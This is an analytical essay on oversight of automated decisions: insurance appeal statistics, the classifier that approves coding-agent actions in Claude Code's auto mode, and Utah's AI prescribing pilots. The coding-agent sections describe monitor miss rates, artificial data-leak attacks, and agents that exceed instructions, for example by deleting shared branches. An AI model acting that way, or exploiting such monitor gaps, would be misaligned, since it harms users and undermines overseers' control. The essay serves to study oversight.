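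An agency could do well in its audits by defining errors narrowly, as the veterans' appeals board did in its own reviews. Caputo would add external auditors, including inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, because an agency's own auditors may lack independence. The external auditors would need to choose the standard for what counts as an error, as well as check the paperwork. Even a good audit measures the system's average performance, so a patient whose case was decided wrongly would still need an appeal.

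### How insurance appeals turn out

Many Americans already depend on appeals to correct wrong refusals of medical care. More than half of the people on Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for those aged 65 and over, belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per person, so the insurer has a financial reason to refuse care. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval in advance for some services, usually expensive ones. If the insurer refuses, the patient can go without the service, pay for it, or appeal to the insurer.

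In 2024, the latest year with complete figures, insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research organization KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, or about 470,000, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of those at least partly. Reviewing only appeals saves a lot of work, since there was fewer than one appeal for every 100 requests.

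KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) provides more recent figures for the largest insurers, which denied 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the appealed denials. Insurers didn't have to report how many appeals they received, so the figures lack this essential number. The change from 2024 may also partly reflect a different averaging method, because the 2025 averages weight insurers by membership instead of by requests. UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, has few requests per member and denies an unusually high share of them, so weighting by membership gives its denials more weight.

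The Medicare Advantage figures don't identify which denials AI made. KFF notes that insurers use AI to review requests, and a bill in Congress would require them to report how many requests they approved or denied using such technology. Insurers' clinical staff also help make the initial decisions. The figures therefore can't show whether AI decides well, but they can show how much an overseer learns from appeals, whether AI or a person made the original decision.

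### Why the error rate could be 9% or 98%

Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, v the share of those that the insurer overturns, and u the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. Suppose for now that every reversal corrects a wrong denial and every denial the insurer upholds is right. The share of all denials that are wrong is then

e = a·v + (1 − a)·u

In 2024, 11.5% of denials were appealed (a = 0.115) and 80.7% of appealed denials were overturned (v = 0.807), so e = 0.093 + 0.885u, where u is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The share of all denials that were wrong is therefore between 9.3%, if every unappealed denial was right, and 97.8%, if every unappealed denial was wrong. That is between about 380,000 and 4 million denials.

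Both extremes are unlikely, but the appeals data are consistent with any value between them. The width of the range is always 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a different reversal rate would shift the range without narrowing it. If insurers had overturned only 40% of appeals, between 4.6% and 93.1% of denials could have been wrong.

Assuming that every reversal corrected a mistake is also generous. KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document. If none of the reversals corrected a mistake, the bottom of the range falls to zero. If the insurers should also have overturned the denials they upheld, the top rises to 100%.

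Figures for particular services have the same problem. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) collected data on three kinds of care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes the results, and the last column below shows the same calculation applied to them.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Denials that could be wrong |
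|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13%–77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13%–82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17%–99% |

Skilled-nursing denials had by far the highest reversal rate and may have been the worst, but the ranges overlap almost entirely. The insurers might have made more mistakes about long-term hospitals, where they refused most requests and nearly two-thirds of the denials went unappealed.

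### Who appeals, and what waiting costs

People who appeal aren't a random sample of those denied. Some who don't appeal presumably know that their request was weak. But the Medicare Rights Center, which advises people on Medicare, often hears from people who don't know how to begin an appeal or can't wait for the care. The share of denials appealed also varies widely among insurers, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser overturned the smallest share of appeals, 51%, but so few of its denials were appealed that this figure is almost no evidence about the rest.

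A high appeal rate doesn't necessarily mean people have good cases. The government's own Medicare program requires advance approval for only a few services. In 2022, people appealed 19.6% of its denials of non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9%. Perhaps only people with excellent cases appealed equipment denials, or perhaps many others with good cases gave up.

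Insurers may also reverse a denial to avoid outside review. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a loss there would hurt the plan's published quality rating. Plans in Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, and in the Affordable Care Act marketplace face no such automatic review. They overturned 47% and 43% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. The reversal rate may therefore depend on what happens after an appeal fails as well as on how many denials were wrong.

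The most extreme figures come from skilled nursing facilities. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports on June 2024 decisions by 19 insurers that cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care. NaviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth, handled half of the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided themselves, and insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

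An overturn rate of 99.7% means that either nearly every appealed denial was wrong or the insurer gave way to almost anyone who appealed. In the second case, the appeal hardly reviews the decision, and whether patients get the care depends on whether they persist.

Denials can be profitable even for an insurer that loses nearly every appeal. Across the 19 insurers, 18% of skilled-nursing denials were appealed and 95% of those appeals succeeded, so about 83% of denials stood. The government's program paid an average of $16,000 for such a stay in 2023. At that price, each denial would save an insurer about $13,000 on average, before subtracting the cost of any new request or of the care the patient gets instead.

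Even when an appeal succeeds, the care comes late. The first denial delayed the care in the table by five or six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital. Inpatient rehabilitation patients include people recovering from strokes and brain injuries, so the delay may also affect their health.

Fees and discretionary appeals look like poor choices for insurance, because about four in five appeals succeed at least in part, yet people appeal fewer than one denial in eight. The free assistants that Cohen and colleagues suggest would be more useful, although the people they help might win less often because some would have weaker cases. A falling reversal rate could then indicate that the appeals system was reaching more people.

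### Nobody appeals a wrong approval

A patient who gets care that the rules don't cover has no reason to complain, and neither does the hospital that provides it. Of the 52.8 million decisions in 2024, 48.7 million were full approvals. If 1% of those approvals were wrong, insurers made about 490,000 such errors, more than the total number of denials they overturned. None of the wrong approvals would appear in the appeals data, so an AI trained on appeals would drift towards approval unless the insurer, which saves money on denials, pushed it towards denial.

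Auditors do look for wrong approvals. HHS OIG's *Unclear Medicare Requirements Led to Differing Interpretations of Inpatient Rehabilitation Facility Documentation* (2026) describes an earlier audit of rehabilitation stays that Medicare had paid for, which concluded that $5.7 billion, or 84% of the money audited, had gone to care that wasn't reasonable and necessary. The rehabilitation industry objected, and HHS OIG's follow-up found that people were interpreting unclear rules differently. The 84% is a doubtful error rate, but it still makes the 54% denial rate for rehabilitation harder to interpret, because if even a good part of the 84% is right, many of those denials could be right too.

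Organ allocation, which Cohen and colleagues consider especially suitable for appeals, is less one-sided. When a kidney goes to the wrong patient, the patient who should have received it has a reason to object. But that patient would have to find out before the transplant, because an appeal can't get the kidney back afterward. This limits how far organ allocation can rely on human review only after a complaint.

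### What a random sample adds

A small random sample can reveal a lot about denials. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) used a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Coding experts reviewed the files, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them. The report estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2014–2016, insurers had overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed.

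ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reported that 33 of the 247 sampled denials, or 13%, were wrong. Treating this as a simple random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 18%. Common Dreams (2022) reported that the sample represented 12,273 denials, so the insurers wrongly denied about 1,600 requests that week. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. At that approval rate, wrong denials would be about 0.7% of all requests. Both percentages can be right, but the 13% is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a denial.

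The sample also puts limits on the errors that appeals miss. People appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019. If that rate applied to these insurers and 13% of their denials were wrong, then even if every appeal challenged a wrong denial, at least 5.5% of all denials were wrong and unappealed, which is more than two-fifths of the wrong denials. Between 6% and 14% of the unappealed denials were wrong, however the reversals are interpreted. Sampling error makes these limits less precise, but they are far tighter than any the appeals data could provide.

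The unappealed denials were therefore probably correct much more often than the reversal rate suggests, which is some support for letting patients decide, by appealing, which denials get reviewed. But the unappealed denials still included a large share of the mistakes. The result may not describe current practice, because a rule that took effect for 2024 restricted insurers' use of their own stricter criteria, one of the main causes of wrong denials in the sample.

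Reading the files also showed why the denials were wrong. Some insurers had required an X-ray before approving a more advanced scan, although Medicare's rules did not. Others had asked for documents when the records they already had were sufficient. An insurer applies a criterion like the X-ray rule to every similar request, so it is the kind of problem Cohen and colleagues would review de novo. HHS OIG found another such pattern by comparing requests for skilled nursing care in June 2024. Insurers denied 40% of requests for nursing home residents and 11% of the rest.

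A system that relied on appeals could add random checks with little extra work. If reviewers drew 400 of the roughly 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed in 2024 and found 40 wrong, the estimate of u would be 10%, give or take 3 points. Still assuming that the appeals were decided correctly, the error rate for all denials would be about 18%, with an interval of roughly 16% to 21%, which narrows the range from 88 points to about 5. The precision depends on the number of files read and hardly at all on the number of denials, so a similarly precise estimate for each service or insurer would need about 400 files of its own.

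Reviewing another 400 files, drawn from the approvals, would help estimate how common the errors that nobody appeals are. If 8 of them were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with an interval of about 1% to 4%. That is imprecise, but a 2% rate would mean nearly a million wrong approvals a year, more than the roughly 740,000 wrong denials in the same example. Overseers would then have to decide how much worse it is to refuse necessary care than to pay for unnecessary care, a question that doesn't arise when they look only at appeals.

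Reviewers of the sample would need to decide each case without knowing the insurer's decision, and they should work quickly enough for wrongly denied patients to get their care. Insurers would have to record which decisions an AI made. If the error rates were around 10% and truly differed by 6 points, comparing 400 unappealed denials by AI with 400 by people would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

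## Approving the actions of coding agents

Review on appeal works only if someone can complain in time to prevent the harm, and a coding agent can delete a database in under a second. A coding agent is a language model connected to a programmer's computer. The programmer gives it a task, such as fixing a failing test. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. It might read a dozen files, edit two of them, install a package, run the tests and upload the change. Long tasks can take hundreds of actions.

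The usual safeguard has been for the agent to ask the programmer before acting. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval of every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Requiring a person to approve every action a coding agent takes is uniform review at a rate of 100%. The same person gets the same kind of prompt whether the agent is about to correct a spelling mistake or wipe a server. The review comes before the action, which is an advantage, but the person has to keep catching bad actions over hundreds of prompts.

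### Approval fatigue

People who approve a lot of prompts tend to stop reading them, a tendency developers call approval fatigue. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of inattention than a high approval rate, since nearly all of the commands may have been fine. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and Anthropic found that many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

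*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even an attentive user couldn't have made an informed choice.

Many developers who carefully review the code their agent writes still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Chance could easily explain this difference. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions, because a deleted file or a leaked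 password may leave no trace in the finished code.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may be more likely both to hear about problems and to approve things without close review, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

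### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic introduced an alternative called auto mode in March 2026 and began making it the default in August. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, describes a fixed order of steps. With some exceptions, it works like this:

1. Claude Code checks the action against the user's own rules, which can allow, forbid or require a prompt for particular commands. It sets aside any "allow" rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
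2. If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review, apart from certain protected files.
3. A separate AI model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again.

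The agent can edit files inside the project without approval because programmers normally keep their code in a version control system such as Git, which stores earlier versions and shows every change. A programmer can read the agent's edits at the end and undo the bad ones. Reviewing each edit beforehand would therefore prevent very little additional harm and would take attention the programmer needs for other things.

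Git can restore only what someone has saved in it. The command `git reset --hard`, which returns a project to its last saved state, is harmless unless the project has unsaved work, which it can destroy. Whether an action can be reversed therefore depends on the situation as well as the command. In this case, Claude Code checks for unsaved work first and shows the classifier the result.

Reversibility is also only one of the criteria. The default rules block force-pushing (overwriting a project's shared history), mass deletion of cloud storage and sending sensitive data outside, all of which may be impossible to undo. But they also block changes to shared infrastructure and disabling automatic checks, which someone might be able to reverse after other people had suffered the consequences.

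The classifier is a Claude model, currently Sonnet 5 by default. In the design Anthropic described in March, it first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, leaning towards blocking, and reasons at length only about actions that fail this first test. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. It performed worse in tests when it was also given the explanations and the results of earlier actions. Tan and colleagues similarly advised hiding the AI's reasoning from human reviewers at first.

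Much of the classifier's job is deciding what the user authorized. In one example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode is supposed to block this because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible.

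A person reviews the agent's actions when one of the user's own rules requires it, when the classifier has blocked too many actions, or when the agent uses a tool that always needs consent. Users can also ask the agent for a plan and approve it before any editing starts. To authorize an action the classifier has blocked, the user has to write a message naming the specific danger, such as overwriting a particular branch, and this takes more thought than clicking "yes".

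Auto mode is a form of graduated deference in which another AI takes over most of the checking. It has no random floor, meaning that no step in its decision order sends a random sample of permitted actions to a person.

### The August 2026 test

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, without any dangerous command being run. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

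Anthropic also gives the number that only one of them stopped, which is enough to work out the rest.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so someone who reads the same prompt is a poor backup.

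The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, though some of it could reflect differences between the testers who had long sessions and those who didn't.

However, fatigue explains only a small part of the testers' misses. If they had all performed as well as the ones who saw the dangerous command early, they would have caught 17% instead of 13.6%, so showing them fewer prompts of the same kind would still have left most of the dangerous commands unnoticed. The testers may have arrived with the habit of clicking "yes", not understood the commands, or not cared much about a project that wasn't theirs.

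### False alarms and a harder test

A classifier that blocked every command would score 100% on the August test, so the result means little without a false-alarm rate. Anthropic doesn't give one for that test, but the earlier results from March include one, measured on real commands from the company's employees.

| Test | Actions | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
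| March, employees' ordinary use | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| March, real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 52 | 17% | – |
| March, artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| August, dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not given |

Even with a false-alarm rate of only 0.4%, most blocks could be mistakes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the classifier would then stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 safe ones. This is tolerable because a wrong refusal usually does little harm (M in the formula is low), since the agent tries another way and the user may never notice. The classifier can therefore be much stricter than a benefits reviewer could be.

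Anthropic gave up some safety to reduce false alarms. The quick first judgment alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases and blocked 8.5% of safe actions. Adding the slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

The drop in the miss rate from 17% in March to 11% in August doesn't show that the classifier improved, because clearly dangerous commands should be easier to recognize than an eager agent's plausible mistakes. The March test also had only 52 cases, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That test can't be used to compare the classifier with people either, because Anthropic chose some of the cases because an employee had refused the action.

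### Weighing the vendor's evidence

Anthropic sells the product it tested and benefits when agents can work for hours without stopping. The human side of the comparison is the most doubtful, because developers working on their own systems have more to lose than paid testers and know which server is important. But they would need to catch about six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier. The ranking therefore probably holds for typical users, but it may not for a careful expert. In March, Anthropic itself wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. It still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers are using).

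The company's evidence from real use is weaker. From sessions in May and June that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model did the grading, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode ones, serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 in auto mode, which reverses the result. (The 1% and 3% are invented.)

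Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week trial of artificial attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the classifier was not just fitted to known attacks.

Another worry is that one Claude model is checking another. If both misjudge an action in the same way, the agent will propose something harmful and the classifier will approve it. The August test can't measure this because researchers, not the agent, chose the dangerous commands. The 52 cases from March are more relevant because an agent attempted those actions, and the classifier's miss rate on them was higher. Shared blind spots could explain the higher rate, but so could harder cases or luck, and the sample is too small to tell which. Hiding the agent's explanations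 keeps them from influencing the classifier, but doesn't prevent mistakes that both models would make independently. Running a classifier from a different company on the same cases would be a reasonable way to find out how much this matters.

### What experienced users do

Experienced users had already moved away from approving every action before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study published in February, draws on millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. The share passed 40% among the most experienced users, those with roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.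 (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

The extra interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than they might seem. Developers most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting is a good way to stop an hour of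 misguided editing, but it doesn't help once an irreversible command has finished.

Developers also don't seem to vary their trust by type of work as much as graduated deference requires. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities, from documentation to security. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for only 2%. Developers who gave agents more independence in one activity tended to do so in others. Most of the remaining variation could reflect individual preferences or noise, so some developers may carefully vary their trust by activity, but they don't agree on which activities warrant more of it.

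### When more review makes things worse

Sending more actions to a person could eventually let more dangerous ones through. Turan explores this with a simulation in which a program scores the risk of each of 125 actions. Actions with low scores run immediately, and the rest go to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action during the first C reviews. Each further review lowers the catch rate by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20% and stays there. With C = 25, for example, the catch rate falls to 20% by the 65th review.

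| Reviews before fatigue starts (C) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If people review too few of a coding agent's actions, dangerous ones that the scoring program misses will go through, but a reviewer given too many will tire and miss dangerous actions too. Safety is therefore highest somewhere in between, and a reviewer who tires more slowly should get more actions to review.

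No human took part in this simulation. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption about fatigue, and suggests a study that measures how quickly real reviewers tire. The best share of actions to review also depends on the mix of cases. About two-thirds of Turan's 125 actions were dangerous by the simulation's definition, which included anything that needed approval. Dangerous actions would be far less common in ordinary coding, so the 64% shouldn't be used as a target.

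The underlying trade-off is more general than the simulation. Suppose a reviewer's queue already contains D dangerous actions on average, and adding one more case lowers the catch rate for all of them by a small amount k. If the new case has a probability p of being dangerous and the reviewer catches dangerous cases at a rate d, adding it helps only if

p·d > D·k, or p > D·k/d.

Suppose a queue contains 10 dangerous actions, the reviewer catches 50% of them, and each additional case lowers that rate by 0.2 percentage points. Adding a command then increases the expected number of dangerous actions caught only if p, the chance that the command is dangerous, is above 4%. A command with a 1% chance should stay out of the queue, even if reviewing it takes no time.

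The testers' results suggest roughly how good the sorting would have to be. If people catch 17% of dangerous commands in the first half of a 100-prompt session and 5% in the second, they catch 11% on average. With a filter that sent them only 50 prompts and let everything else run, they would still catch 17% of the dangerous commands they saw. The filter would improve safety only if those 50 prompts included more than about 65% of the dangerous commands. Even if it sent them every dangerous command, they would miss 83%.

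An independent experiment found no benefit from fewer prompts, although it was too short to tire participants much. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

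| How people gave permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Approved actions that an AI passed on to them | 10 | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules beforehand (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | About 40% |

The AI passed all seven unrequested actions to people for review, yet people blocked them no more often than when they had to approve every action. The blocking rate was 6 points lower, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

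The poor result for rules set in advance is a bigger problem for graduated deference. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions to them, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Yan didn't isolate the reason, and recruited some of this group later than the others. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since users can welcome help they didn't request. Still, a tier that only postpones the decision gives no protection if the person then approves the action. Auto mode avoids this problem by blocking actions first.

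Oversight can also decline more slowly, in a way that a short break wouldn't fix. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. Judges in the overloaded appeals courts still knew how to review a case properly, but a programmer who hasn't written such commands for two years might miss the bad one even when fully rested.

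### Moving attention to plans and irreversible steps

According to Anthropic, users reject only 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents. People evidently read the plans. Many of these rejections are probably requests for changes, because users ask for changes by choosing to keep planning, which counts as a rejection. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous actions.

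Plans suit human reviewers better than shell commands do. A plan arrives once per task, and the user can judge better than any model whether it is what they wanted. Reviewing a shell command mostly requires predicting what it will do, and an AI may well be better at that. A command also gives the reviewer less information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and displays of file changes were the most informative approval requests, while most requests in real products showed only a single-line command. In the survey, developers who inspected displays of changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

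A plan doesn't fully determine what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. "Update the database" can be a good plan and still lead to a command that empties the wrong table. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan normally also starts auto mode, so the classifier has to catch such mistakes. Plan review therefore works best with a check on the irreversible steps.

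The advice to reserve human approval for irreversible steps is older than auto mode. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) traces it to Shavit and colleagues, who recommended human approval for any consequential or irreversible action. Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, also seem rare enough for people to review. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Claude made that estimate by looking at each action separately, and it often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

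Sorting actions by their consequences is still the weak point. Yan tested how well a Claude model could recognize the consequences of 120 software tools from their descriptions, and simulated rules that each forbade one type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was usually confident when it was wrong.

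As a rough illustration, if an agent took 10,000 actions, 80 of them irreversible, the 14% and 4% error rates would give a person about 466 prompts instead of 10,000. Only 69 of those prompts would concern irreversible actions, and the other 11 irreversible actions would run without review. As in the earlier example of mislabelled cases, good reviewers can't make up for these labelling errors. Yan's test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so sorting may be more accurate in ordinary use.

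Those 466 prompts would also need to look different, because the testers caught so few dangerous commands even early in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that each prompt show whether the user could recover from the action. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or deadline pressure. That is a problem for proposals such as *Hedwig* (2026), in which the agent's independence depends on the developer's past responses. *Hedwig* starts from the sound observation that developers want strict control over some files and actions and light control over others. But if the system treats every approval as a considered judgment, it will give the agent the most independence where the developer has stopped reading the prompts.

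Nobody has yet tested the whole arrangement with developers on real projects. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends quick review for routine changes and closer review for changes to security or infrastructure, but adds that future studies need to determine whether this preserves productivity and whether developers find ways around it. In the meantime, a company could have an expert examine a random sample of the actions that its agents ran without review. Most developers would first need to start keeping records, since only 20% of respondents to a survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did.

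## Review that loosens with a track record: AI prescriptions in Utah

Few developers keep records of what their coding agents do without review. Utah requires such records from companies that want an AI to prescribe medicine, and uses them to decide how closely doctors must check the AI's prescriptions. On October 5, 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Doctors approve every prescription at first, and the checks become lighter if the AI does well.

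Patients in the Utah pilot enter basic health information and upload photos of their face, and the AI analyzes the photos and recommends an acne treatment (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). They then check in weekly, and those who aren't improving move to a clinician. The AI can select only from preapproved treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The starting price is $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

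For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out. For roughly the next 400 or 500 (published accounts differ), the AI issues prescriptions itself and doctors review them afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The state's rules for this kind of pilot, as described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, are stricter at first and looser later. They require approval from two independent doctors, then weekly reviews, then monthly samples of at least 10% of prescriptions. If two doctors each catch 80% of errors independently, together they catch 96%, though less if they tend to miss the same ones.

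### The earlier pilot

In Utah's first prescribing pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic can renew an existing prescription for a chronic condition for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change the treatment. Deseret News (2026) reports Doctronic's claim that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. The 10% sample in the table comes from the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

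| | Nolla Health | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | New acne prescriptions | Renewals for chronic conditions |
| Doctors approve beforehand | First 100 patients | First 250 renewals in each medication group |
| Later review | All prescriptions for a time, then a sample | All renewals for a time, then a random sample of about 10% |
| Agreement with doctors, according to the company | Over 96% | 99% |

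Doctronic's pilot has moved slowly. According to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), a practitioner was still authorizing every request on November 4, 2026, more than a year after the state's start date for the pilot. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board had asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing reasoned that the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor was reviewing every refill.

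That is true only if the doctors catch the AI's mistakes. If Doctronic's 99% figure is right, a doctor has reason to object to about one renewal in 100, and the people who approved coding agents' commands showed how easily reviewers approve things without checking them carefully. The reviewing doctors may also have a conflict of interest. ASCO AI in Oncology notes that Nolla's chief medical adviser belongs to the team overseeing its pilot. As with the veterans' board, every error such a reviewer records makes their own organization look worse. But the state has independent firms examine decision logs, which should help if the firms judge the cases afresh.

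### What 100 or 500 good decisions can establish

The rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3% after 100 checks that find no errors, and at about 0.6% after 500. These limits are somewhat higher if the doctors miss some errors.

Nolla doesn't need a perfect record and probably won't have one. If doctors agree with 96% of its recommendations, the chance that they agree with all of the first 100 is under 2%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks for at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, with no missed "hard stops", the cases that the AI must block or hand to a person. A weaker AI could still meet the agreement threshold by chance. With a true agreement rate of 93%, it would have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% over 100 cases and about a 10% chance over 300.

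Agreement is also only a rough measure of accuracy. Two good doctors may prefer different creams, and a tired doctor may approve a bad choice. A 4% disagreement rate could include several dangerous errors or none. Doctronic's reports are more useful because the company also grades each disagreement by risk. In the first two monthly reports, the grades ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

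According to the same update, nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about three months. This is weak evidence about the AI, because a practitioner had to authorize every renewal. If the AI recommends something dangerous and the doctor stops it, the patient is unharmed and there is no incident to report. During the first stage, the doctors' corrections are much better evidence of how the AI would do alone.

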